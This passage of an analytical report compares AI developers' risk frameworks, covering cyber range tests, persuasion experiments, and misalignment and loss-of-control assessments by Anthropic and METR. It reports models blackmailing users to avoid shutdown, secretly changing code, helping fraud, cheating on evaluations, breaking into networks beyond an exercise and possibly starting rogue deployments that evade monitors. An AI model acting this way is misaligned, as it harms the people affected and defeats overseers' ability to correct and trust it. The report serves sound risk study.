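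Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate in that setting is above about 74%. The biology trial, with 153 people, supported a much weaker conclusion. The cyber test was also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median cost of $168 a run for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model's twelve runs would have cost about $2,000. The median run took 15.4 hours, about three times the figure in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

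The models had only a goal, and they worked out new techniques to reach it. That is close to OpenAI's description of Critical, in which a model devises and carries out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. But the conditions favoured the attacker in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the models' own cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't describe what a member of the public can do with them.
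- The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching it and nobody responded to the break-in.
- A mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
- Some standard protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September onwards.

Zorz adds that the network was small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. It is hard to know whether a real company would be easier or harder to attack. Old software and careless staff give an attacker more openings, but a real company's cloud security tools might have caught the model.

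The lack of defenders is the most important limitation. AISI notes that a model in its earlier ranges faced no penalty for setting off an alert, so it had no reason to avoid detection. The result shows that the models can find a way into a hardened network, but not that they could do it before somebody noticed and cut them off.

AISI also did not measure uplift. It tested the models alone, but a skilled criminal working with a model might do better than either could separately. Tests for the High level in particular would have to measure uplift, because the concern there is more attacks by more people.

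### Why scores can be too low

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in a test. When testers do it badly, the model looks safer than it is. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. According to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026), the gap closed once the models were given a cheap harness, which is software around a model that lets it use tools and keeps it on track. The original ranking had therefore partly measured the lack of a harness, which an attacker could have added.

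The testers' budget has a similar effect. Most tests limit how much computing power a model may use on a task. AISI has found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and even how fast the field seems to be advancing. A company that spends $20 a run may conclude that a model can't do something it does reliably for $200. A developer that publishes a low score should report the budget with it.

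OpenAI tries to test models as an attacker would use them, with the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version that rarely refuses. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), it says testers should also consider retraining the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. It still treats any single result as a lower bound on what users might achieve later.

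Scores can also be too high. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches an answer in a way the testers didn't intend passes without showing the skill being tested, although finding that way may take some skill. Testers can only tell whether this happened by reading what the model did, which is hard when a single run of GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardest range used about 73 million tokens, or pieces of text.

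### When a test can no longer rule out danger

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It can still identify a weak model, but it can't separate one that is just good enough from one that is far better. The public benchmark on which Astra scored 100% was saturated. AISI's hardest range is now saturated for the Astra models, only eight months after a model first completed an easier one. Irregular's set of short, well-defined tasks is nearly saturated, since GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once.

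OpenAI could replace its saturated benchmark within weeks because software makers publish new flaws all the time. Biology has no such supply of new problems that testers can mark quickly and safely. An exam on laboratory troubleshooting is useful while models fail it, since a model that can't explain why a step went wrong won't be much help to a novice. Once models pass, the developer can no longer make that argument, but the pass is only weak evidence of danger, because novices with good advice may still fail in the lab.

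In February 2026 Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity" and cited it as one reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The laboratory trial it had supported didn't settle the question, partly because better models were available by the time such studies finished.

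Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic had already turned on its stricter safeguards for relevant models in May 2025, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. It considers this a success and says the cost was reasonable. But the ambiguity undermined another purpose of the thresholds. Anthropic had hoped to show governments and other companies evidence that a model had crossed one and persuade them to act too, but inconclusive evidence was a weak argument for doing so.

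Anthropic gave two more reasons: governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later, more capable models. As an example of the second, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting models from theft, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

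Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

A good objection to the argument from ambiguity is that when a company can't tell whether its model has crossed a line, the cautious response is to assume that it has. Anthropic did this in 2025, and OpenAI largely did the same with Astra the following year. Uncertainty about the tests supports lower thresholds and earlier safeguards, so it is an odd reason to make fewer binding promises. A company could also benefit from poor tests if an unclear result released it from its commitments.

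Anthropic's best answer is that the reasons work together. Acting on a possibility is easy to defend when the safeguard isn't too demanding, and much harder when it might be unachievable and competitors have no such obligation. This is a fair point about the higher levels, but it rests mainly on how demanding the safeguards are and on the lack of cooperation, and Anthropic would have faced both problems even with perfect tests. The ambiguity is real and explains why the old thresholds failed to persuade other people, but it does little to justify Anthropic binding itself less tightly.

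A threshold written now should specify what happens when it is unclear whether a model has crossed it. For example, a rule might require safeguards once a model passes the quick tests and keep them in place until a slower study shows that they aren't needed. The burden then falls on the company, which can pay for the study, and any delay extends the safeguards instead of postponing them.

### Attackers, defences and the likelihood of harm

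A developer couldn't estimate how much harm to expect from a capability score alone, even if the score were perfect, because harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, how often they try, and what obstacles they face.

Hypothetical figures show how much the number of would-be attackers matters. Suppose a novice who tries to make a pathogen has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without a model, and a model doubles that chance. If 50 people try each year, the expected number of successes rises from 0.05 to 0.1 a year, or one extra success every twenty years. If 5,000 people try, it rises from 5 to 10 a year. An uplift trial would give the same ratio of 2 in both cases. It can't measure the number of would-be attackers, because its participants are volunteers paid to do a laboratory task.

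OpenAI considers the likelihood of harm only after a model has reached a threshold, when it judges whether the safeguards are good enough. This order makes sense because a developer can test its model but can't survey potential attackers. "High" and "Critical" are therefore grades of ability rather than estimates of danger.

Defences can improve as fast as attacks, at least for a while. In September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. The same AI skills that could help an attacker had helped companies find their own flaws first. David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still expected attackers to gain more, because defenders can't use AI as freely.

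A fix also protects only those who install it. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC head Richard Horne blames the coming danger on weaknesses "that have been tolerated for far too long", which AI now lets people find and exploit on a huge scale. A hospital with ten-year-old software faces a serious risk even from a model that would make no progress on AISI's hardest cyber range.

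The increase in attacks did come, with the NCSC announcing on 24 November "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses. They were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. These tools changed the speed, scale and price of attacks, but gave a typical attacker no ability that was previously out of reach.

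OpenAI's High level does mention the scale of attacks, so OpenAI foresaw something like this. But a developer applies the level to its own new models, one at a time, and much of this rise came from models that other people had already released, so no score on Astra could have predicted it.

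## Deciding whether harmful manipulation belongs on the list

OpenAI and the EU have made opposite decisions about whether to track a model's ability to change what people believe and do. OpenAI tracked it for sixteen months and then dropped it, while the EU made it one of the four risks that every signatory of its Code must assess. Researchers have since published experiments with tens of thousands of people, so anyone drawing up a list now has better evidence than either had.

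### The record from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Organisation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Makes persuasion one of its four tracked categories |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Removes persuasion, without making it a Research Category |
| July 2025 | EU | Specifies harmful manipulation in the Code |
| September 2025 | Google | Adds a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation |
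| May 2026 | OpenAI | Lists harmful manipulation in its legal framework, without tiers |

OpenAI set its top level for persuasion very high in 2023. To reach it, a model would have to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief that went against their interests, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. According to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AI to be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

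Google calls its level exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to make severe harm more likely. Google recommends the same protection against theft as for its weapons and cyber levels. It argues against stricter protection because harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI dropped the domain for similar reasons, while Google kept it and limited the safeguards.

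The names persuasion and harmful manipulation also refer to different things. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation as the part of it that bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. A doctor who explains trial results to a hesitant patient is persuading without manipulating, whereas inventing a shortage to hurry the patient would be manipulation. A capability list has to start from persuasion, since that is the ability, and describe the manipulative uses in the threat model.

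### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI's formal reason for removing persuasion was that persuasion risks don't fit its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for technical standards and state laws that help people trace where AI content came from.

OpenAI's remaining argument is that monitoring works better than testing, a view it kept in its 2026 legal framework. It restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse. The argument has some merit, because a chat in which a model argues for a tax cut looks the same whether a student or a foreign government asked for it, and the difference may only show up across thousands of accounts.

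In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI found the decision to drop persuasion reasonable. The researcher said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more ambiguous danger than weapons or hacking. Persuasion can also do good, as when chatbots in one study got people to question conspiracy theories. But having good uses doesn't distinguish persuasion from the domains OpenAI kept, since biological knowledge also helps people find cures.

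Other experts told Goldman and Kahn that the removal was a mistake. Courtney Radsch said it ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni objected that models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen worried that companies might drop risks from their frameworks just as AI systems came close to posing them. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, and thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as something for regulation and its own usage rules to address.

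In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that persuasion requires a response from society but denies that this excuses the developer. He also objects that OpenAI didn't even keep persuasion as a Research Category.

Other laws may not cover the risk either. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) points out that the AI Act treats election-related systems as high-risk only if someone intends them to influence elections. Such intent is hard to prove for a tool with many uses, so the organisation welcomed the Code's explicit mention of harmful manipulation.

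### Political persuasion in 2025

The largest experiments come from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared these ratings with those of people who'd had no persuasive conversation.

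The average set-up shifted opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and prompt would shift it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. GPT-4.5 was also 52% more persuasive in a chat than through a 200-word written message.

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence shifted views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. A tester who used only the simple instruction would therefore underestimate how persuasive the model can be, as happens with poor elicitation in the cyber tests.

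Later training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. A tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that were apparently the same size differed by 3.5 points. The more persuasive version dates from 27 March 2025, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework 19 days later. This supports Bogen's concern about timing, though it doesn't show that OpenAI knew about the increase.

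The extra information was often wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. But a model they told to make things up was no more persuasive. False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly, so training a model to persuade may also make it misleading.

These results cover what paid participants said they believed immediately after a chat. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. To change opinion across a population, a campaign would also have to persuade people to have these conversations without pay. Hackenburg and colleagues think it is unclear how many would sit through a long political discussion with a chatbot.

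### Google DeepMind's staged choices

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether people would act, as well as whether their opinions changed. They ran nine studies on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, while the rest read cards that favoured one side. For one group, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear. For another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

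The table compares the first of these groups with the people who read cards. The figures are odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The first column covers only people who initially leaned the other way.

| Subject | Switched to the side the model argued for | Gave up or staked bonus money |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
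| Investment | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Health | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

In the investment task, 65% of those who talked to the model switched sides, compared with 35% of those who read cards. The effects on spending were smaller, and only the effect in the investment task was clearly above zero. That effect is hard to interpret because participants staked money on whatever strategy they ended up with. Some may have become more confident in their own choice rather than more obedient to the model.

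The researchers also counted manipulative techniques in the policy conversations. These techniques appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't, but the two groups of participants changed their minds at similar rates. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. So a developer can't judge how dangerous a model is by counting manipulative phrases. The counts are also unreliable in difficult cases, where the automated marker matched human judgements only 57% of the time.

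These were staged choices about invented funds, supplements and charities, with a few dollars at stake. For ethical reasons, the researchers couldn't cause real harm. They also acknowledge that studying one person at a time only partly addresses manipulation of whole societies, and that they didn't test models as tools for writing propaganda. Results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so British findings on political persuasion may not apply elsewhere.

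### AI against expert persuaders

The newest experiments compare AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in four studies. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

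The AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Coaching the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said didn't significantly improve their results. But when the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Its advantage seems to come mostly from how fast and how much it writes.

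In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered the opinion questions, typically ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The researchers could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders. They also detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

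The follow-up is the best evidence so far on whether the change lasts, and it suggests that a single conversation has a small long-term effect. If a campaign got one in ten voters to have one such conversation, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 1.3 points at first, of which 0.2 points would remain ten months later. Several conversations might have a larger effect, but this has not been tested. For an election, the change only has to last until polling day, so the first figure may be more relevant to a campaign in its final week.

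### Running the domain through the five criteria

Harmful manipulation meets the **plausibility** criterion. During an epidemic, for example, a hostile state could use AI to talk hundreds of thousands of people out of a vaccine, and thousands could die. The experiments support the first step, that AI can change minds, although they didn't test health decisions of this kind. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

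The **net new** criterion is met for small groups but doubtful for rich ones. At £12 an hour, the lowest rate in the 2026 experiments, a million 14-minute conversations would cost about £2.8 million in wages. A government could have paid for that in 2021, but a small group with little money couldn't. The AI would also be more persuasive than the people hired at that rate, who shifted opinion by only 4.7 points.

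Persuasion is clearly **measurable** before release, and testers have measured it far more precisely than biological uplift. Google DeepMind's paper describes the methods behind the manipulation results it published with Gemini 3 Pro. The dispute is over whether such results closely track the potential for severe harm, as OpenAI requires. They vary by subject and country, the effects fade, and no trial can show how many people a campaign would reach. But OpenAI accepts exam questions as a proxy for help with biological weapons, even though they poorly predict what novices achieve in a laboratory, so rejecting persuasion as unmeasurable would be inconsistent.

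Whether harmful manipulation is **severe** enough depends mostly on what the list counts as harm. The vaccine case would meet OpenAI's definition, but a manipulated election would meet it only if it led to deaths or enormous losses. The EU's broad types of harm, by contrast, include damage to society as a whole. A model that reached OpenAI's old Critical level, at which it could convince almost anyone to act against their interests, could surely cause severe harm. OpenAI can fairly say that current models are nowhere near that level, but a framework is supposed to set thresholds for abilities that models don't have yet.

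**Instantaneous or irremediable.** This criterion is also disputed. Opinions drift back, and a government can answer a false rumour, which supports Google's view that society has time to respond. But an election result can stand for years after the voters have changed their minds again. The defences may also be weaker than Google and OpenAI assume. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. The researchers also cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, so tracing the origin of content may not help much.

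With three of the five criteria in dispute, OpenAI has a defensible case for keeping persuasion off its main list. Its case for leaving persuasion off the research list is much weaker, because an ability doesn't have to meet all five criteria to be included there. OpenAI still covers a small part of the domain, since its definition of long-range autonomy includes successful "social engineering", or tricking people into giving access. That covers deceiving an employee during a cyberattack, but not influencing a population.

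A new list should include harmful manipulation as a research entry, worded as an ability: "the model can change the beliefs and actions of large numbers of people through conversation." The entry should name at least one threat model, such as a campaign in the last week before an election, and state that the link between test results and severe harm is unproven.

### Testing and monitoring together

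Companies that signed the EU Code can't list harmful manipulation only as a research entry, because the Code requires them to set tiers for it. They could base these tiers on the 2026 experiments. The first tier could cover models that persuade better than professional canvassers, as current models already do in text. A higher tier could cover models whose effect grows over repeated conversations and is still large months later.

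According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the EU's AI Office explained to the signatories on 17 July 2026 how providers can use information about what people do with a released model to assess systemic risks. The discussion covered systemic risks in general, and CADE doesn't mention manipulation being discussed. The AI Office presented usage information as a complement to tests before release, while OpenAI would rather rely on it in place of tests for many manipulation risks.

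Monitoring alone would miss some important cases. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open model to choose its most persuasive replies, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can run a model of that size on their own hardware, where no developer monitors its use. A developer could also influence people by deciding which positions its model will argue for, and its monitoring team is unlikely to report that.

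Estimating the effect of misuse of a company's own products requires both methods. A trial before release measures how much one conversation sways one person, and monitoring shows how many such conversations are taking place. OpenAI already collects the second kind of information, but without the first it can't tell whether a campaign that reached 100,000 people changed many minds or hardly any.

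## Classifying autonomy and loss of control

Developers also need to test and monitor for the risk that a model acts against its makers' wishes. They list this risk under several names, which refer to both abilities and outcomes. Autonomy is the ability to work for a long time without human direction. Automated AI research is also an ability, but it worries people mainly because it could speed up progress in every other domain. Loss of control is an outcome, like an epidemic or a power cut, and no model can cause it through ability alone.

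Putting "the model can" in front of an entry works as a check for two of these. A tester can find out whether "the model can work unsupervised for a day" or "the model can design and run a machine-learning experiment". The check doesn't work for "the model can escape its developer's control", because whether that is true depends partly on what the developer gives the model access to, who is watching it and how fast they could switch it off. Whether an escape ever happens also depends on whether the model would try.

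The agent that stopped a medical supplier's shipments needed ability, propensity and affordances to do so. The case of the novice with a pathogen is simpler because a person supplies the motive, so the developer can concentrate on what the model is able to do.

Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb avoids the question of propensity by assuming that somebody misuses the model or that it is misaligned. This is a sensible way to decide which models need a closer look, but a developer that stopped there would rate two equally capable models as equally dangerous, even if one regularly ignored its instructions and the other never did.

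### How developers divide the subject

In 2025 OpenAI split its former model autonomy category between its tracked list and its research list. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company. It also points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against such models.

This arrangement caused a dispute within a year. In February, safety experts said that OpenAI had failed to apply the required misalignment safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High cyber capability (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the duty applied only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not demonstrated. But long-range autonomy was a Research Category without a threshold. The binding duty therefore depended on an ability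 that OpenAI had no agreed way to measure, and critics couldn't show that the condition was met. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July reportedly worked on their own for days, which is fairly good evidence of long-range autonomy, but the safeguards were meant to prevent that kind of event.

Google groups machine-learning research with misalignment. One practical reason for this is that a company that hands its research to AI agents gives them access to code, training data and safety tests, where a misaligned model could do lasting damage. The drawback is that automated research could be dangerous even if the models were perfectly obedient. For example, it might give one company or country a sudden lead in weapons, which better alignment wouldn't prevent.

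Anthropic has one threshold for automated research and another for what it calls high-stakes sabotage opportunities. The second depends on what a model can access and do where it is deployed, so the same model can raise this concern in one job and not in another. In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the threat as a model with "access to powerful affordances within an organization" that tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions and so makes serious harm more likely later.

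Anthropic adopted this category fairly late. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) note that the company's policy had until then mainly addressed human misuse. They judged the risk from models deployed as of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic still called the threat "Sabotage" in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). By August it had changed the heading to "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", which describes the model's aims and its surroundings instead of the act.

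| Document | Ability | Propensity | Affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy on the research list | Undermining safeguards, on the research list | Large-scale internal use, for models with High cyber capability |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Levels for research ability, stealth and situational awareness | Can justify accepting a model at the lower misalignment level | High-risk uses inside the company |
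| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Threshold for automated research | Argued case by case in Risk Reports | Threshold for sabotage opportunities |
| EU Code | Listed as a source of risk | Listed as a source of risk | Listed as a source of risk |

The EU Code has the clearest classification on paper, since it names loss of control as the outcome and lists the three ingredients separately, but it leaves the provider to work out how the ingredients combine.

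### Measuring what a model tends to do

Researchers usually study propensity by observing a model in a staged situation. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues earlier found that, in some scenarios, models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Their updated report adds four case studies in which agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes, and coached whistleblowers.

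These results are harder to use than a cyber score. A model that breaks into a test network once has the ability to do it. But a tester who sees a model blackmail a fictional manager once learns only that the behaviour is possible. The scenario was designed to tempt the model, so the tester has little idea how often the behaviour would happen in an ordinary office.

Tests that find no sabotage can also leave room for many acts of sabotage in deployment. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no sabotage, the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If the company's agents then carry out a million tasks a month, that result is compatible with up to about 3,000 acts of sabotage a month, even if the tests closely resembled the real work and the model couldn't tell them apart.

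The rate also changes with the software and instructions around the model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure during a difficult cyber test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the same model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A developer that reports a propensity should therefore describe the test set-up.

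### Anthropic's model of misalignment risk

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt to combine these elements. It covers models in use on 15 July 2026, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. The report defines misalignment as a property of a computation in a particular context, rather than of the whole model. A computation is misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. The definition excludes honest mistakes.

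Anthropic describes eight pathways to catastrophe:

1. making too little effort on safety research across the board;
2. undermining particular safety research;
3. planting flaws in code to help future misaligned models;
4. corrupting the training data of future models;
5. escaping and operating independently;
6. running undetected inside the company;
7. undermining research at other large AI developers;
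8. undermining decisions in major governments.

All but the last begin inside an AI developer, which lends some support to Google's pairing of misalignment with AI research.

The report then divides the risk from these pathways into three types of misalignment. Known misalignment is any form that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing in conditions so narrow that training and testing could miss it. For each type, the risk is a product:

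risk = P × H × U

P is the probability that misalignment of that type exists. H is the expected catastrophic harm if it exists and nobody intervenes, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Adding the three products gives the risk from the eight pathways. Anthropic separately considers the risks from pathways it hasn't listed and from deliberately engineered misalignment.

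| Type of misalignment | Probability (P) | Expected harm (H) | Share not prevented (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with harm, as low | Rated together with probability, as low | Low |

Based on these ratings, the risk from the eight pathways would be very low, but Anthropic calls it low rather than very low to allow for mistakes in the argument.

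Multiplying the factors shows where a reduction would come from, but the factors are not independent. Several rely on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight the company relies on. In tests, the models were poor at pursuing a hidden aim without leaving signs of it in their written reasoning or actions. If the claim is right, the lack of evidence for pervasive misalignment is a good reason to think there is none, but otherwise it is a much weaker reason, and the monitoring is weaker too.

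To use invented numbers, if P is 1%, H is 1,000 units of harm and U is 40%, the expected harm is 4 units. If the models are better at hiding than Anthropic believes, P might rise to 5% because the reassuring tests count for less, and U to 90% because monitors miss more. That one mistaken assumption would raise the expected harm to 45 units, about eleven times as much. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first did. It also says it might be wrong because models could change suddenly with scale or recognise when someone is testing them.

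Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts that the risk was probably low but objects to much of the reasoning. For example, Anthropic takes comfort from misalignment being context-dependent, but Mowshowitz objects that a model might be misaligned when it is confident nobody is testing it. Such a model could look fine in every test and still be dangerous in use. This objection is hard to answer without evidence from real use.

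Mowshowitz also doubts that safeguards would prevent much harm from pervasive misalignment, because undetected misalignment is unlikely to be under control. This objection is a little too broad. It applies to the part of Anthropic's case that relies on monitoring, since a monitor has to recognise bad behaviour to stop it, but a sealed network or a limit on access restrains a model whether or not anyone suspects it of being misaligned.

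The objection to the eight pathways has the widest consequences for a risk list. Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, but Mowshowitz replies that dealing with eight dangers the company has thought of is little evidence about the ones it hasn't. The report also concentrates on deliberate harm and leaves cyberattack out of its core threat models. The eight pathways don't include breaking into an unrelated company to finish an exercise, which Claude models had done several times by the time the report appeared. In Anthropic's defence, the report is about catastrophes, and none of those break-ins came close to being one.

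### Means, motive and opportunity

METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026. The report assesses whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It divides the question into means, motive and opportunity.

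Means are the harmful actions the agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. These correspond roughly to capability, propensity and affordances. They also resemble Anthropic's three factors, but METR gathers evidence under each heading and makes an overall judgement rather than multiplying them.

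The four companies gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI, and access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of waiting for a model's release. This suits the risk because a rogue deployment could begin with a model that is never released, and because the company's monitoring matters as much as the model does.

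METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they didn't have the means to make one highly robust (able to survive serious efforts to find and stop it). METR did not report any such deployment. It expected the robustness the agents could plausibly achieve to increase substantially over the following months.

This result is more useful than a single "low" because it shows that the risk is low for lack of ability. A company that reads it knows that its margin of safety will shrink as its models improve, unless it compensates with other safeguards.

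METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds a way to describe propensity by plotting incidents by overreach and deceptiveness. The plot distinguishes an agent that openly does far more than anyone asked from one that does slightly too much and hides it. Clearer limits on the task may help with the first agent but will do little about the second.

The assessment had serious limits as a check on the companies. Each could withdraw without the public finding out, and could remove or anonymise private information about itself. METR tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell from the report which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

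### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR later reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but unlike Anthropic, they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

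The "low" ratings rest on different reasons, which imply very different levels of risk from future models. If a model is safe because its training gave it good aims, a more capable successor trained in the same way may also be safe. But when a model is safe only because it can't yet do much damage, each gain in capability makes it less safe. A risk register should therefore record which factor the rating depends on as well as the rating itself.

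The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions.

METR had more access when it examined automated AI research. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on this subject. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

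This was hard to settle even though AI research is an ability and Anthropic can watch its own models doing it, partly because the threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the pace before AI assistance. Anthropic can measure how fast it is moving, but it has to estimate how fast it would have moved with the same staff and computers and no AI. Direct tests don't settle the question either, because no particular score corresponds to a doubled pace. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2 on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, which suggest growing ability.

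Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. With automated research, the facts that would show how close the danger is are also the company's trade secrets, whereas knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified by the state.

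### The Claude incidents by time, cause and domain

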